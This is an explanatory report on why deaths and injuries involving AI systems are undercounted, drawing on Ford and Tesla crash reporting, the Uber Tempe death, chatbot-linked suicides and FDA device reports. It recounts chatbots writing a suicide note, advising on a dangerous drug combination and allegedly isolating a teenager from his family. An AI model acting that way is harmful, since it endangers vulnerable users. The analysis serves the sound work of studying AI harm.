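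On the evening of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph on a highway in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda that had stopped in its lane, killing the Honda's driver. Investigators never established why the Honda had stopped. Its driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas limit for driving. A woman in another car had swerved around the Honda. In the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver looked at the road for no more than one second in total, in three short glances away from the navigation screen. Each glance reset the timer on the car's distraction alarm, so the system classed him as attentive.

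At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, another Mach-E was doing 72 mph through a work zone in Philadelphia where the limit was 45. According to the police, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra, and both men died. The Mach-E's driver had been drinking, and a hospital test three and a half hours later put her blood alcohol at 0.126 grams per deciliter. Another test found cannabis. She was probably also looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators tried this in a similar car, the camera registered looking at the phone as looking at the road.

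Neither driver braked or steered away before impact, nor did BlueCruise. Ford told the investigators that it did not expect current camera and radar systems to reliably recognise a stationary car at such speeds at night. Ford had also designed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph, because false alarms could make the car brake suddenly in traffic.

Both drivers told the police on the night of their crash that the car had been driving itself. The San Antonio driver named BlueCruise, and the Philadelphia driver said "auto drive". But Ford learned of the San Antonio crash only on March 8, nearly two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum that Ford employees read. Ford filed a federal report the next day. Learning of and reporting the Philadelphia crash took Ford a month. A state police officer asked an NTSB investigator whether the board knew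 anything about BlueCruise, the board contacted Ford, and Ford then reported the crash.

Ford already had some of the evidence on its own computers, but it had built its BlueCruise data programs to evaluate the system, not to find crashes. The San Antonio car had transmitted data on its speed and the driver's gaze until six seconds before the crash. The Philadelphia car had started an automatic emergency call two seconds after impact, and Ford received data from that call, including whether the airbags had gone off. A separate program had collected data on the same driver's attention while BlueCruise was on. Neither dataset recorded both BlueCruise use and airbag deployment, and Ford evidently had no routine for combining them.

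### What the wrecked cars had recorded

Even with access to the cars, investigators had difficulty finding out whether BlueCruise had been on. In San Antonio, the main BlueCruise module had saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was the cause, although the car's hazard lights were still flashing when police arrived. In Philadelphia, the module worked but kept only two seconds of data from before the impact. Investigators needed Ford's help to read the data, and Ford needed a special tool from a supplier. Without that help, the NTSB concluded, neither the board nor the local police could have established that BlueCruise was on; they would have had only the drivers' statements.

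Federal rules require a car's event data recorder to store data such as speed and braking, but not the use of partial automation. A 2024 amendment lengthened the recording from five seconds to 20 but didn't add automation data. The NTSB had asked for that data in 2017, after investigating a fatal crash in Florida. NHTSA put a first step towards such a rule on its agenda in 2024 and dropped it in 2025. The European Union requires carmakers to record whether safety and accident-avoidance systems were active, which in practice covers partial automation.

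The board concluded that NHTSA's database probably doesn't include all the crashes involving partial automation. In letters sent in April, NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require three things of new cars with such systems:

- The car should notify its manufacturer of any crash that the order covers.
- It should record whether partial automation was available and in use, along with driver alerts and system faults.
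- Its driver monitoring should catch repeated short distractions and tell a phone from the road.

The board also asked Ford to improve its driver monitoring, and to keep automatic emergency braking on and limit speeding whenever BlueCruise is in use. It did not ask Ford to change how the company learns about crashes, because it wanted NHTSA to impose that change on every carmaker. In the investigation, Ford defended its design by discussing false alarms and the limits of sensors, but that defence did not address how slowly it had learned of the deaths.

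### Why better data can make a carmaker look worse

From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 partial-automation crashes. Sixteen of the reports came from a driver or a driver's representative, and at most two came from the car's own data. Over the same period, Tesla reported 2,439 such crashes, about 85% of the total for all carmakers. Nine carmakers reported fewer than ten each, although more than half of the 2023 models from a group of major manufacturers were available with partial automation.

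Tesla learned of 83% of the crashes it reported from data its cars sent. Excluding those crashes, it reported about 415, roughly as many as all the other carmakers together; including them, it reported nearly six times as many. Without the data, Tesla would have reported more than 415, because it would have learned of some of the other crashes through complaints or lawsuits. Much of Tesla's share clearly comes from how it finds out about crashes. Tesla owners probably also use partial automation for more miles than any other carmaker's customers, and without mileage figures nobody can tell how much each factor contributes.

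Fatal crashes show the same imbalance. *Tesla autopilot fsd crash report delay nhtsa*, a news article on a 2025 inquiry, counted 43 fatal crashes reported under the order, 40 of them by Tesla. Two of the other three were presumably the BlueCruise crashes. If one driver had not posted on a forum and one police officer had not asked a question, Tesla might have accounted for 40 of 41 reported fatal crashes, and Ford would have looked safer.

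Tesla's reported crashes have kept rising. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, found 236 reported crashes for July 2026 with either Autopilot or Full Self-Driving on, four of them fatal. Full Self-Driving, despite its name, is partial automation that a driver must supervise. The July figure was a record even though the 2025 amendment had narrowed the reporting rules, so looser rules can't explain it. Possible explanations include more cars, more use, better detection and more dangerous driving.

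### When the best-informed company is late

Tesla's data has gaps too. In October 2025, NHTSA told the company in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that many of its reports were about crashes that had happened several months or more before. The letter lists more than 100 of them. NHTSA understood that the data sources Tesla had set up to find reportable crashes had not worked as intended, and that Tesla had then begun going back through older data. The agency also asked about system outages and faulty communication modules in the cars.

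NHTSA asked why Tesla had not filed a report under the order for a crash that killed four people. Tesla had blamed a drunk driver, according to the headline of the news article that NHTSA cited. NHTSA also asked what Tesla does when the car's data doesn't support an allegation in a complaint or lawsuit. Tesla may have believed that its system was off. But an allegation is enough to require a report, so a company that rejects a customer's account based on its own data could leave out crashes it must report.

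During another investigation, into how Full Self-Driving works when its cameras are impaired, Tesla told regulators that limits in its data and labelling may have led it to under-report crashes involving impaired cameras, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. NHTSA had by then identified nine crashes, up from four.

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal point out in a letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) that a violent enough crash can destroy the equipment that sends data for automatic reporting. They say this has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. The company is also more likely to hear about a fatal crash from the police, the press or a lawyer, so it won't necessarily go unreported. But reporting the worst crashes then depends more on people, which reduces the advantage of having telemetry report them automatically.

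The senators also object to Tesla's safety statistics, which count a crash as involving Full Self-Driving only if the system was on within five seconds of it. If the driver took control ten seconds before impact, the crash belongs in the federal file but not in Tesla's figures. The two counts could therefore differ even if each is accurate under its own definition.

### What the public can see

NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies may ask it to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation software, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the description of the crash. NHTSA can read the full reports, but these fields stay hidden from the public while the agency's lawyers decide whether the request is justified. The public version also leaves out the exact day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number, which makes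 it hard to match a report to a police file.

By October 15, 2026, Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* had identified nine fatal crashes that the police and press had described as ordinary accidents, but in which Tesla had told NHTSA that driver assistance was on. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, found that Tesla had redacted the description in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none. The reporters compared the remaining details, such as the city, month, car model and time of day, with local news about fatal crashes, and accepted a match only if no other crash that month fitted.

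In May 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left the road in Clute, Texas, hit a park pool and killed its 23-year-old driver. Police mentioned a possible medical episode. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* reports that Tesla's filing listed the driver-assistance system as "verified engaged" at 104 mph, which no police statement or news story had mentioned. In Moraine, Ohio, a Tesla killed a motorcyclist at an intersection, and the press called it only a sedan. In Lake Mary, Florida, a truck hit a Model 3 that had stopped in a live highway lane, and troopers said they could not explain why the car was there. A very similar crash followed in Mesa, Arizona. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two such deaths in which Tesla had redacted the reasons for the stop.

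In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that an ongoing investigation had found another three cases in the federal filings.

These matches show only that an AI system was involved, though Electrek sometimes implies more. The site campaigns against the redactions and treats a left turn or a rolling stop as a sign of Full Self-Driving, which is plausible but unconfirmed. The driver in Clute may have fallen ill, and Electrek mentions another Texas crash in which Tesla said the driver had overridden the system. The redacted description might answer such questions, or it might contain only what Tesla's engineers inferred from the data.

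These Tesla crashes weaken the argument, drawn from *The Guardian*'s count of police killings, that a database built from news can catch most deaths. Newspapers covered the crashes without knowing about the automation. Lambert says the public had never connected any of the four fatal crashes from July 2026 to Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. An incident database that relied on the original news stories would have had no reason to include them.

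### What an officer can write down

Even when a police form has a field for automation, the officer may be unable to check the answer. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, the drivers volunteered the information. To confirm it, an officer would have needed data from Ford, and one Pennsylvania officer took a month to start seeking that data through a federal agency. In Clute, the driver was dead and could not be asked. At an ordinary crash, an officer has at best the driver's word, and a driver who fears a careless driving charge could have reasons to blame the automation or not mention it.

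If the police don't know that automation was involved in a fatal crash, NHTSA's national file won't show it either. A blank or a "no" is particularly risky for researchers. If an officer ticks "no" because nobody mentioned automation, a researcher who compares automated with manual driving will count the crash as manual. The mistake makes automation look better in two ways, because it removes one crash from the automated total and adds one to the manual total.

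Death certificates are even less likely to show an AI system's role. The autopsy of the Honda's driver in San Antonio found that he died of head and brain injuries, and a certifier could record that cause without knowing that BlueCruise was involved.

### How many crashes nobody hears about

The BlueCruise crashes show that a carmaker can be unaware of a fatal crash for weeks while its customer and the police know that the system was on, but not how often this happens. Both crashes eventually reached the federal file, and a crash that never reached it would be much harder to find.

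Three of Ford's 35 reports, or about 9%, concerned fatal crashes, compared with 40 of Tesla's roughly 2,300, or under 2%. We would expect this difference if Ford hears mainly about its worst crashes. At Tesla's ratio, three fatal crashes would go with about 170 reportable ones, so Ford would have missed around 135. But with only three fatal crashes, allowing for chance, the total could be anywhere from about 35, in which case Ford missed none, to about 500. Ford also limits hands-free driving to highways, where crashes happen at high speed and a larger share may be fatal.

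Comparing crashes per mile also can't reliably show how many crashes Ford missed, because the order doesn't require Ford or Tesla to submit mileage. Suppose Ford's customers crashed as often per mile with partial automation as Tesla's. If they drove a tenth as many miles with it, Ford should have had about 244 reportable crashes and heard of only one in seven. If they drove a hundredth as many, Ford should have had about 24, fewer than it reported.

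## Whether the AI caused the harm when a person also acted

Even when everyone agrees that an AI system was on, they can disagree about whether it caused the harm. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The software's log and a video of Vasquez showed investigators, almost to the tenth of a second, what each had been doing, but what caused the death still depends on how "cause" is defined.

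### What happened in Tempe

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away and the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier movement history, so it predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane when she was walking into the car's path.

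The system registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had made it wait one second before any emergency braking, and it gave Vasquez no warning during that second. They had also designed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. A rough calculation from the system's braking limits suggests it needed to start braking about two seconds before impact to stop in time. It had detected something in the road three and a half seconds before it needed to start braking.

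Vasquez looked down at the centre console six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She had spent about a third of the drive looking there, and her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone (Newsday, 2023).

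The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and the state's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. In its findings, it described the software's errors as a limitation whose risk Uber had failed to manage. The board states that it does not assign blame, but a researcher who sorted crashes by official probable cause would put this one under distracted driving.

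Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. Uber had cut its crews to a single safety driver less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019).

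### Three meanings of "cause"

A necessary cause is one that passes the "but-for" test, which courts use as well as the AI Incident Database's editors. Herzberg's death had at least four causes that probably pass it:

| Change to the events | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The software identifies Herzberg correctly | Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact |
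| Vasquez watches the road | The NTSB thought she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe |
| Uber leaves Volvo's own emergency braking on | In Volvo's simulations, the car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three |
| Herzberg does not cross there | No crash |

Volvo's simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so that result may be somewhat optimistic. But all four claims can be true together, because one death can have several necessary causes. If 100 deaths each had four necessary causes, the totals for the causes would add up to 400. An agency that recorded only one cause per death would leave out the other three.

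A contributing cause helps bring about a harm, even if the harm might have happened without it. If two people push a stalled car over a cliff and either could have done it alone, both pushes contributed even though neither was necessary.

Sometimes the evidence shows only that something made a harm more likely across a group, and it may be impossible to identify the individual cases in which it made the difference. Suppose 100 people died by suicide in one year after telling a chatbot that they wanted to die. Without the chatbot, 80 of them would still have died that year, and the chatbot prevented no other deaths. Reviewers who read the conversations find that the chatbot encouraged suicide or gave practical help with it in 35 of the cases.

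| What the researcher counts | Deaths |
|---|---|
| AI involvement | 100 |
| Deaths in which the chatbot contributed, judging by the conversations | 35 |
| Extra deaths due to the raised risk | 20 |
| Deaths in which the chatbot was more likely than not a necessary cause, judging by the group's risk alone | 0 |

The last figure is zero because each of the 100 deaths has only a one-in-five chance of being one of the 20 extra ones. A reviewer who knew nothing else would conclude in all 100 cases that the chatbot probably hadn't made the difference, and would be wrong in 20 of them. The reviewer would conclude otherwise only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk. Requiring proof in each case can therefore miss every attributable death, and counting every conversation about suicide can give a figure five times too high.

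### Why blame tends to settle on a person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system often takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. As automation takes over, the operator has less to do, pays less attention and loses practice, but the designers still rely on that person to step in during an emergency, when the task is hardest. If the automation hands over control as designed, it counts as having worked, so only the person can be said to have failed. One of Elish's main examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic, which killed 228 people. The pilots mishandled an emergency after the automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand.

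Elish wrote before Vasquez was prosecuted, but had noted how quickly attention turned to her. Within days of the crash, the Tempe police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charges against the driver. The prosecution fits Elish's argument fairly well, but less well on the question of control, since Vasquez, like the distracted BlueCruise drivers, had a working brake pedal and a clear view of the road. Her difficulty was monotony, as she had already completed the route 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency". Uber could therefore have foreseen her lapse, but that doesn't mean she was unable to look up.

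Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had traced them to the manufacturer after months of inquiry. Elish expects people to blame the operator mainly right after a highly publicised accident, which is also when reporters write many of the stories that incident databases collect.

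The idea has since spread beyond vehicles. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies it to a nurse blamed for failing to catch a medical chatbot's dangerous recommendation. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when the person's teammate was an AI system rather than another human.

The pattern depends on who gives the instructions, however. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people about an invented case in which a user told an AI system to make money and it hacked into bank accounts. Participants rated the AI system's causal role at 80 out of 100 and the user's at 42. When the user had ordered the hacking, the user scored 82 and the AI system 62. But when the AI system gave the instruction and the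 person did the hacking, participants consistently gave the person the larger causal role. Chatbot deaths resemble this last case, since the software produces words and the person acts. If coroners and reporters share the same intuition, they will tend to leave the chatbot out of their reports, although findings about a bank hacking may not apply to suicides.

Blame can also move to the person who was hurt. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 mock jurors invented cases, including a fake kidnapping and a harmful weight-loss plan. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that software is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again on the same facts. Some of the AI system's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed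 the system, depending on the method of calculation. Officials could shift blame in the same way if their form lists people but not software.

Organisations seldom provide the missing explanation themselves. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined public responses to 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found that knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. Incidents in which one known organisation had both built and run the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with a response. Those with no known developer or operator made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes, and the responses came from victims, schools and lawmakers.

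Of the 163 reports that editors had tagged as responses, only five were official statements from the organisation responsible, and none of the five gave enough technical detail for others to learn what had gone wrong. Companies that commented indirectly often blamed a user or a third party. When a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson pointed out that customers could tailor it. Only 48 incidents had any tagged response, so these proportions could easily shift. But a database built from such material will often record that an AI system was involved without reliably explaining what difference the system made.

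Richards and colleagues also found an exception to Elish's pattern. After several Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles, journalists began to blame Tesla instead of the drivers. One such crash can look like driver carelessness, but a series suggests that the car has trouble with parked emergency vehicles. Such a series is hard to find if crash records don't mention the automation.

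### Two deaths and the conversations behind them

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in February 2025. Her therapist, parents and best friend had not known she was suicidal. In July, the friend looked on Rottenberg's laptop and found that she had been confiding for months in a ChatGPT persona called Harry. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described this in an essay reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The conversations run to nearly 1,800 pages, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

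The chatbot advised Rottenberg to seek professional help and gave her the number of a crisis line. It twice refused to write a suicide note, but wrote one the third time she asked. A psychologist who read the conversations for NPR thought the chatbot should have explored why she would not confide in her therapist. But Rottenberg had set up the persona with a prompt that told it not to refer her to professionals and to keep everything private, according to WKBW, a Buffalo television station. Reiley believes that without the chatbot her daughter would have opened up more to the people around her, and that "she might be alive today".

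Whether this death is attributable to AI depends partly on what the chatbot is compared with. Without a chatbot, Rottenberg might have told a friend or nobody. With one that responded as a good therapist would, she might have got help. If she would have died without any chatbot but lived with a better one, then the chatbot she used failed to prevent her death but did not bring it about. The death would still count as AI-attributable, since proper behaviour by the chatbot would have prevented it, but a comparison only with a world without chatbots would leave it out.

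In the second case, Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died of an overdose at his family's home in San Jose, California, at the end of May 2025. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) describes 18 months of his ChatGPT conversations, which his mother, Leila Turner-Scott, came across when she opened his computer to look for his friends' contact details. ChatGPT at first refused to advise him about drugs but later gave him specific advice on taking them, sometimes in an encouraging tone.

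On his last night, Nelson asked about combining two drugs. The chatbot warned that the combination was dangerous and told him not to take the second drug if he had been drinking, but it also suggested how to take it. The toxicology report found both drugs and alcohol, so he had ignored an important part of the advice. A toxicologist told SFGATE that he would never have recommended the combination at any dose. Turner-Scott accepts that taking drugs was her son's choice but considers the chatbot a major contributor to his death.

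Matt Raine makes a stronger claim about his son Adam, who died by suicide at 16 in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT about ending his life. "He would be here but for ChatGPT," Raine said, according to The Independent. The three parents use different ideas of cause. Raine claims that the chatbot was necessary for the death, Turner-Scott that it contributed, and Reiley that her daughter might have lived without it. Even a researcher who believed all three would have to choose a definition of cause before counting their children's deaths.

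### What the courts have decided

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT advised their son on how to end his life, helped him write a note and kept him from turning to family and friends (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). The chat logs are evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but the claim that its replies caused the death is an allegation.

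In November 2025 other plaintiffs filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI on a single day, four over suicides and three over other mental health crises. SFGATE reported in 2026 that the first wave of such cases was still in the courts, and quoted a legal scholar who said nobody had yet won a "clean plaintiff victory" against an AI company for harming its customers. Turner-Scott said she did not have the energy to sue, and Rottenberg's parents chose not to. A count of lawsuits at that point would therefore have missed both deaths.

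The best-known case against another company concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who had become strongly attached to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued Character.AI and Google. A federal judge let the case proceed and rejected the companies' argument that free-speech law protected the chatbot's words, according to IBTimes UK's *'ChatGPT Is Not A Therapist'*. The ruling did not decide what caused the boy's death. Psychiatric Times' *The Trial of ChatGPT* (2025), a psychiatrist's commentary, argues that his access to a lethal means mattered more than the dialogue. That may be right, but both could have been necessary, just as Vasquez's inattention and the software's errors were in Tempe.

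Final verdicts would be a poor measure of causation anyway. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a negligence claim in the United States generally requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, damages, but-for causation, and a sufficient legal connection to the injury, which usually depends on whether the injury was foreseeable. A family could prove that a chatbot was a necessary cause and still lose because the company could not have foreseen the harm. Under contributory negligence, a victim who was even slightly at fault recovers nothing. A family can also receive a settlement without any court deciding what caused the death.

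OpenAI has argued in one case that a person who died by suicide had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use. This could greatly affect who pays. But even if a user broke the terms, the chatbot's replies could still have influenced what the user did next.

### What the certificate and the violent-death file would show

Rottenberg's death certificate would ordinarily show a suicide and its method. A certifier in February could not have mentioned the conversations, because nobody knew about them until July. Nelson's certificate would show poisoning, name the substances and probably give the manner of death as accident. A researcher who looked for chatbot deaths only among suicides would miss Nelson's death.

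The most detailed US file on such deaths is the National Violent Death Reporting System, which covers suicides, homicides and killings by police. *Supervised Natural Language Processing Classification of Violent Death Narratives* (Parker, 2025) explains that trained staff read death certificates and reports from police and coroners or medical examiners, then code the contents into more than 600 variables. The file also includes written narratives of the deaths. It has recorded more than 500,000 deaths since 2003 and is growing by about 100,000 a year.

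Parker's account mentions no variable for chatbot use, but it doesn't list every variable, so the system may have one. It is also unclear whether any coroner service routinely records chatbot conversations. A new variable might not help much if it were coded like many of the current ones, which have one value for "yes" and another that combines "no", "not available" and "unknown". A death in which police read every message and found nothing troubling would then be recorded the same way as one in which nobody unlocked the phone.

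The narratives could still include ChatGPT if an investigator thought it worth recording. Researchers already search them for subjects that the variables omit, such as suicides linked to giving up driving. But Parker found that a small language model needed at least 1,500 labelled examples to sort gun homicides with even moderate accuracy, and nobody has published close to that many confirmed chatbot cases. The narratives also vary in length. The median police account was 98 words for Black victims and 132 for white victims, so police may be more likely to omit a brief mention of a chatbot for some groups than for others. Rottenberg's case would be hard to find by any of these methods unless someone had updated the file after July.

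### Fourteen thousand coincidences

The strongest objection to counting these deaths is that chatbots have become so common that many people who die by suicide will have used one. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If 100 million people at average risk use a chatbot, about 14,000 of them will die by suicide in a year even if it has no effect on anyone:

100,000,000 × 14 / 100,000 = 14,000

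Fourteen thousand deaths a year is about 38 a day. If a fifth of users talk to the chatbot on any given day, seven or eight people a day will have used it on the day they die. People also tell chatbots about their distress, as OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% of weekly users suggests. If one in ten of the 14,000 had mentioned suicidal thoughts, families could find 1,400 distressing conversations a year, even with a chatbot that had no effect on suicides. Far fewer cases are known, so their number is no evidence that chatbots cause suicides.

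But the objection doesn't show that the effect is zero. If chatbots raised or lowered the risk by 2%, there would be 280 more or fewer deaths a year, a change that wouldn't stand out in the national suicide total. The figure of 14,000 assumes that users have the same risk as everyone else, which nobody has established. They could be younger or lonelier than average, or more likely to have a job that involves a computer.

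The objection that a suicidal person may have used a chatbot by coincidence is much weaker against the evidence in a particular conversation. Many people die on a day when they have eaten in a restaurant, but that doesn't clear a restaurant that served poisoned soup. If a chatbot gave a person dangerous information that they lacked, or talked them out of telling a parent, the number of unaffected users is irrelevant, because coincidence doesn't explain what the chatbot wrote.

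### Evidence that could separate influence from coincidence

Complete conversations are the best evidence of whether a chatbot contributed. They show who raised the subject, whether the chatbot encouraged the person or urged them to get help, and sometimes whether the person did what it suggested. Excerpts can make the chatbot look better or worse than it was. A reader who saw only the crisis-line number in Rottenberg's conversations would think much better of the chatbot than one who saw only the note. Even the full text can't show what she would have done without the chatbot, so it is weaker evidence that the chatbot was necessary.

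It can help to compare people with themselves over time, for example by checking whether someone used a chatbot more in the week before death than in an ordinary week some months earlier. This controls for lasting differences between people, such as a long history of depression. But it doesn't show that the chatbot contributed to the death, because worsening depression may itself lead someone to use the chatbot more. A change in the chatbot's replies shortly before a change in the person's plans would be stronger evidence than a rise in use.

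Researchers could also compare chatbot users with similar people who don't use chatbots. They would have to measure distress before the use began, because people may start talking to a chatbot when they are already distressed. The Psychiatric Times commentary recommends that psychiatrists add a field for chatbot use to their intake and follow-up notes. Psychiatrists would then record use before anyone knew the outcome, while relatives and reporters usually look for it only after a death. The notes would still miss anyone who had no psychiatrist or who did not admit to using a chatbot.

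A comparison group would have to be very large. Among a million users and a million non-users, both at average risk, researchers would expect about 140 suicides in each group over a year. By chance alone, the difference between the groups would have a standard deviation of about 17. Researchers would have to see about 33 more deaths among users, a rise of nearly a quarter, before they could reasonably rule out chance. They could instead count suicide attempts or emergency visits, which are much more common, but a chatbot might affect those differently than it affects suicides.

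Changes to the model may be the most promising source of evidence, because a company can alter the replies that millions of people receive on a date none of them chose. If a safer version reduced harm, deaths or emergencies should fall among users after the update. They should not fall similarly among non-users, who are a necessary comparison because suicide rates vary with the season and the news. Among 100 million users, about 3,500 would die by suicide in the three months before an update, and about as many in the three months after if the update had no effect. A change of roughly 165 deaths, or 5%, would be enough to rule out chance. A staggered release, in which randomly chosen users get the new version a few weeks early, would provide even better evidence.

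Optional safety features are less useful for this purpose. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which can alert someone the user has named if a conversation raises serious concern about self-harm. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no figures. If people who turned the feature on had a lower suicide rate, the feature might have saved lives, or those people might have been at lower risk to begin with because they had someone they were willing to tell.

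## Whether those who keep the record have reason to leave AI out

OpenAI holds much of the data that researchers would need to test whether ChatGPT affects suicide, and it is also a defendant in lawsuits over several suicides. Similarly, device makers write most of the reports on their own devices, and the US military investigates its own strikes. If such a record doesn't mention AI, the people who wrote it may not have known that AI was involved, or they may have had a reason to leave it out. Better data would fix the lack of knowledge, but people with a reason to leave AI out might still do so.

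### How a device failure reaches the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that reads scans or predicts illness. A manufacturer that learns its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury must tell the FDA, normally within 30 days. It must also report any malfunction that would likely cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The deadline is five working days when the company has to act quickly to protect the public. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but the injury reports normally go to the manufacturer, which then informs the FDA. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases* explains that reporting is optional for doctors and patients. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

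Hospitals and other facilities file only about 0.5% of the reports in MAUDE, and voluntary reporters about 0.7%, according to *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*. The hospitals' share is low partly because of the rule that sends injury reports through the manufacturer, which also means the manufacturer usually decides how to describe what went wrong. *MADE* (2026), which presents a dataset built from device reports, warns that some of the labels come from manufacturers "with potential vested interests".

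*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on devices that use AI. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor with a phone app, accounted for 594 of them. The paper reports that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Its breakdown doesn't support a figure that high, because the four largest product categories hold 776 reports, or 82%. The reports are still very concentrated, but a company may have many reports because its product is bad, because it has a lot of customers or because its safety department is conscientious about reporting.

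Many of the reports also lack basic facts:

| Missing information | Reports on AI-enabled devices | Reports on devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The 73% may be too high, since Babic and colleagues' counts for that field come to 65%. Either way, companies seem more likely to have lacked the missing information than to have hidden it. A company gains little by hiding the date of an event, and some reports describe customers who refused to help or never replied. The glucose monitor accounts for 275 of the 943 reports, and people use it at home rather than in a hospital, which could explain part of the difference between AI-enabled devices and the rest.

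Some companies reported more than they needed to. The file includes reports of two deaths, both of people who used the glucose monitor, and the company described both deaths as unrelated to the device. Another company, HeartFlow, reported an injury after its heart analysis missed a patient's disease, then concluded that one of its analysts had made the mistake and the software had worked. However, HeartFlow reached that conclusion through its own investigation, and Babic and colleagues found very little oversight of such reports.

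Most AI-enabled medical devices don't appear in MAUDE. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched for 903 devices in MAUDE and in the safety notices of 18 European countries. They found 52 in MAUDE and 826 in neither source. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 were among those 826, so about half of the recalled devices had no matching report or notice. A manufacturer can find a fault in its own tests and recall the device before it hurts anyone, and a search by product name will miss some reports, so this doesn't mean that 22 companies suppressed a report.

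### When the software is wrong and a doctor decides

A wrong prediction can harm a patient without anyone thinking of it as a device failure. Suppose a program gives a man's chest scan a 5% chance of showing cancer. The radiologist, who has the final say, sees nothing alarming and sends him home. A year later another doctor finds a tumour. The simplest conclusion is that the radiologist missed it. The FDA will hear about the program only if someone goes back to the first scan, notices that the software scored it, and suspects that the score influenced the radiologist.

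Even someone who knew about the score might not call it a malfunction. If the program is accurate, one in 20 patients with a score of 5% has cancer, and this man could be one of them. Babic and colleagues make the same point about a program that predicts an 80% chance of disease. A single healthy patient doesn't prove it wrong, but if it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 are ill, it clearly has a problem. A hospital would find that out only by comparing many predictions with what later happened to the patients, but the reporting system deals with one event at a time.

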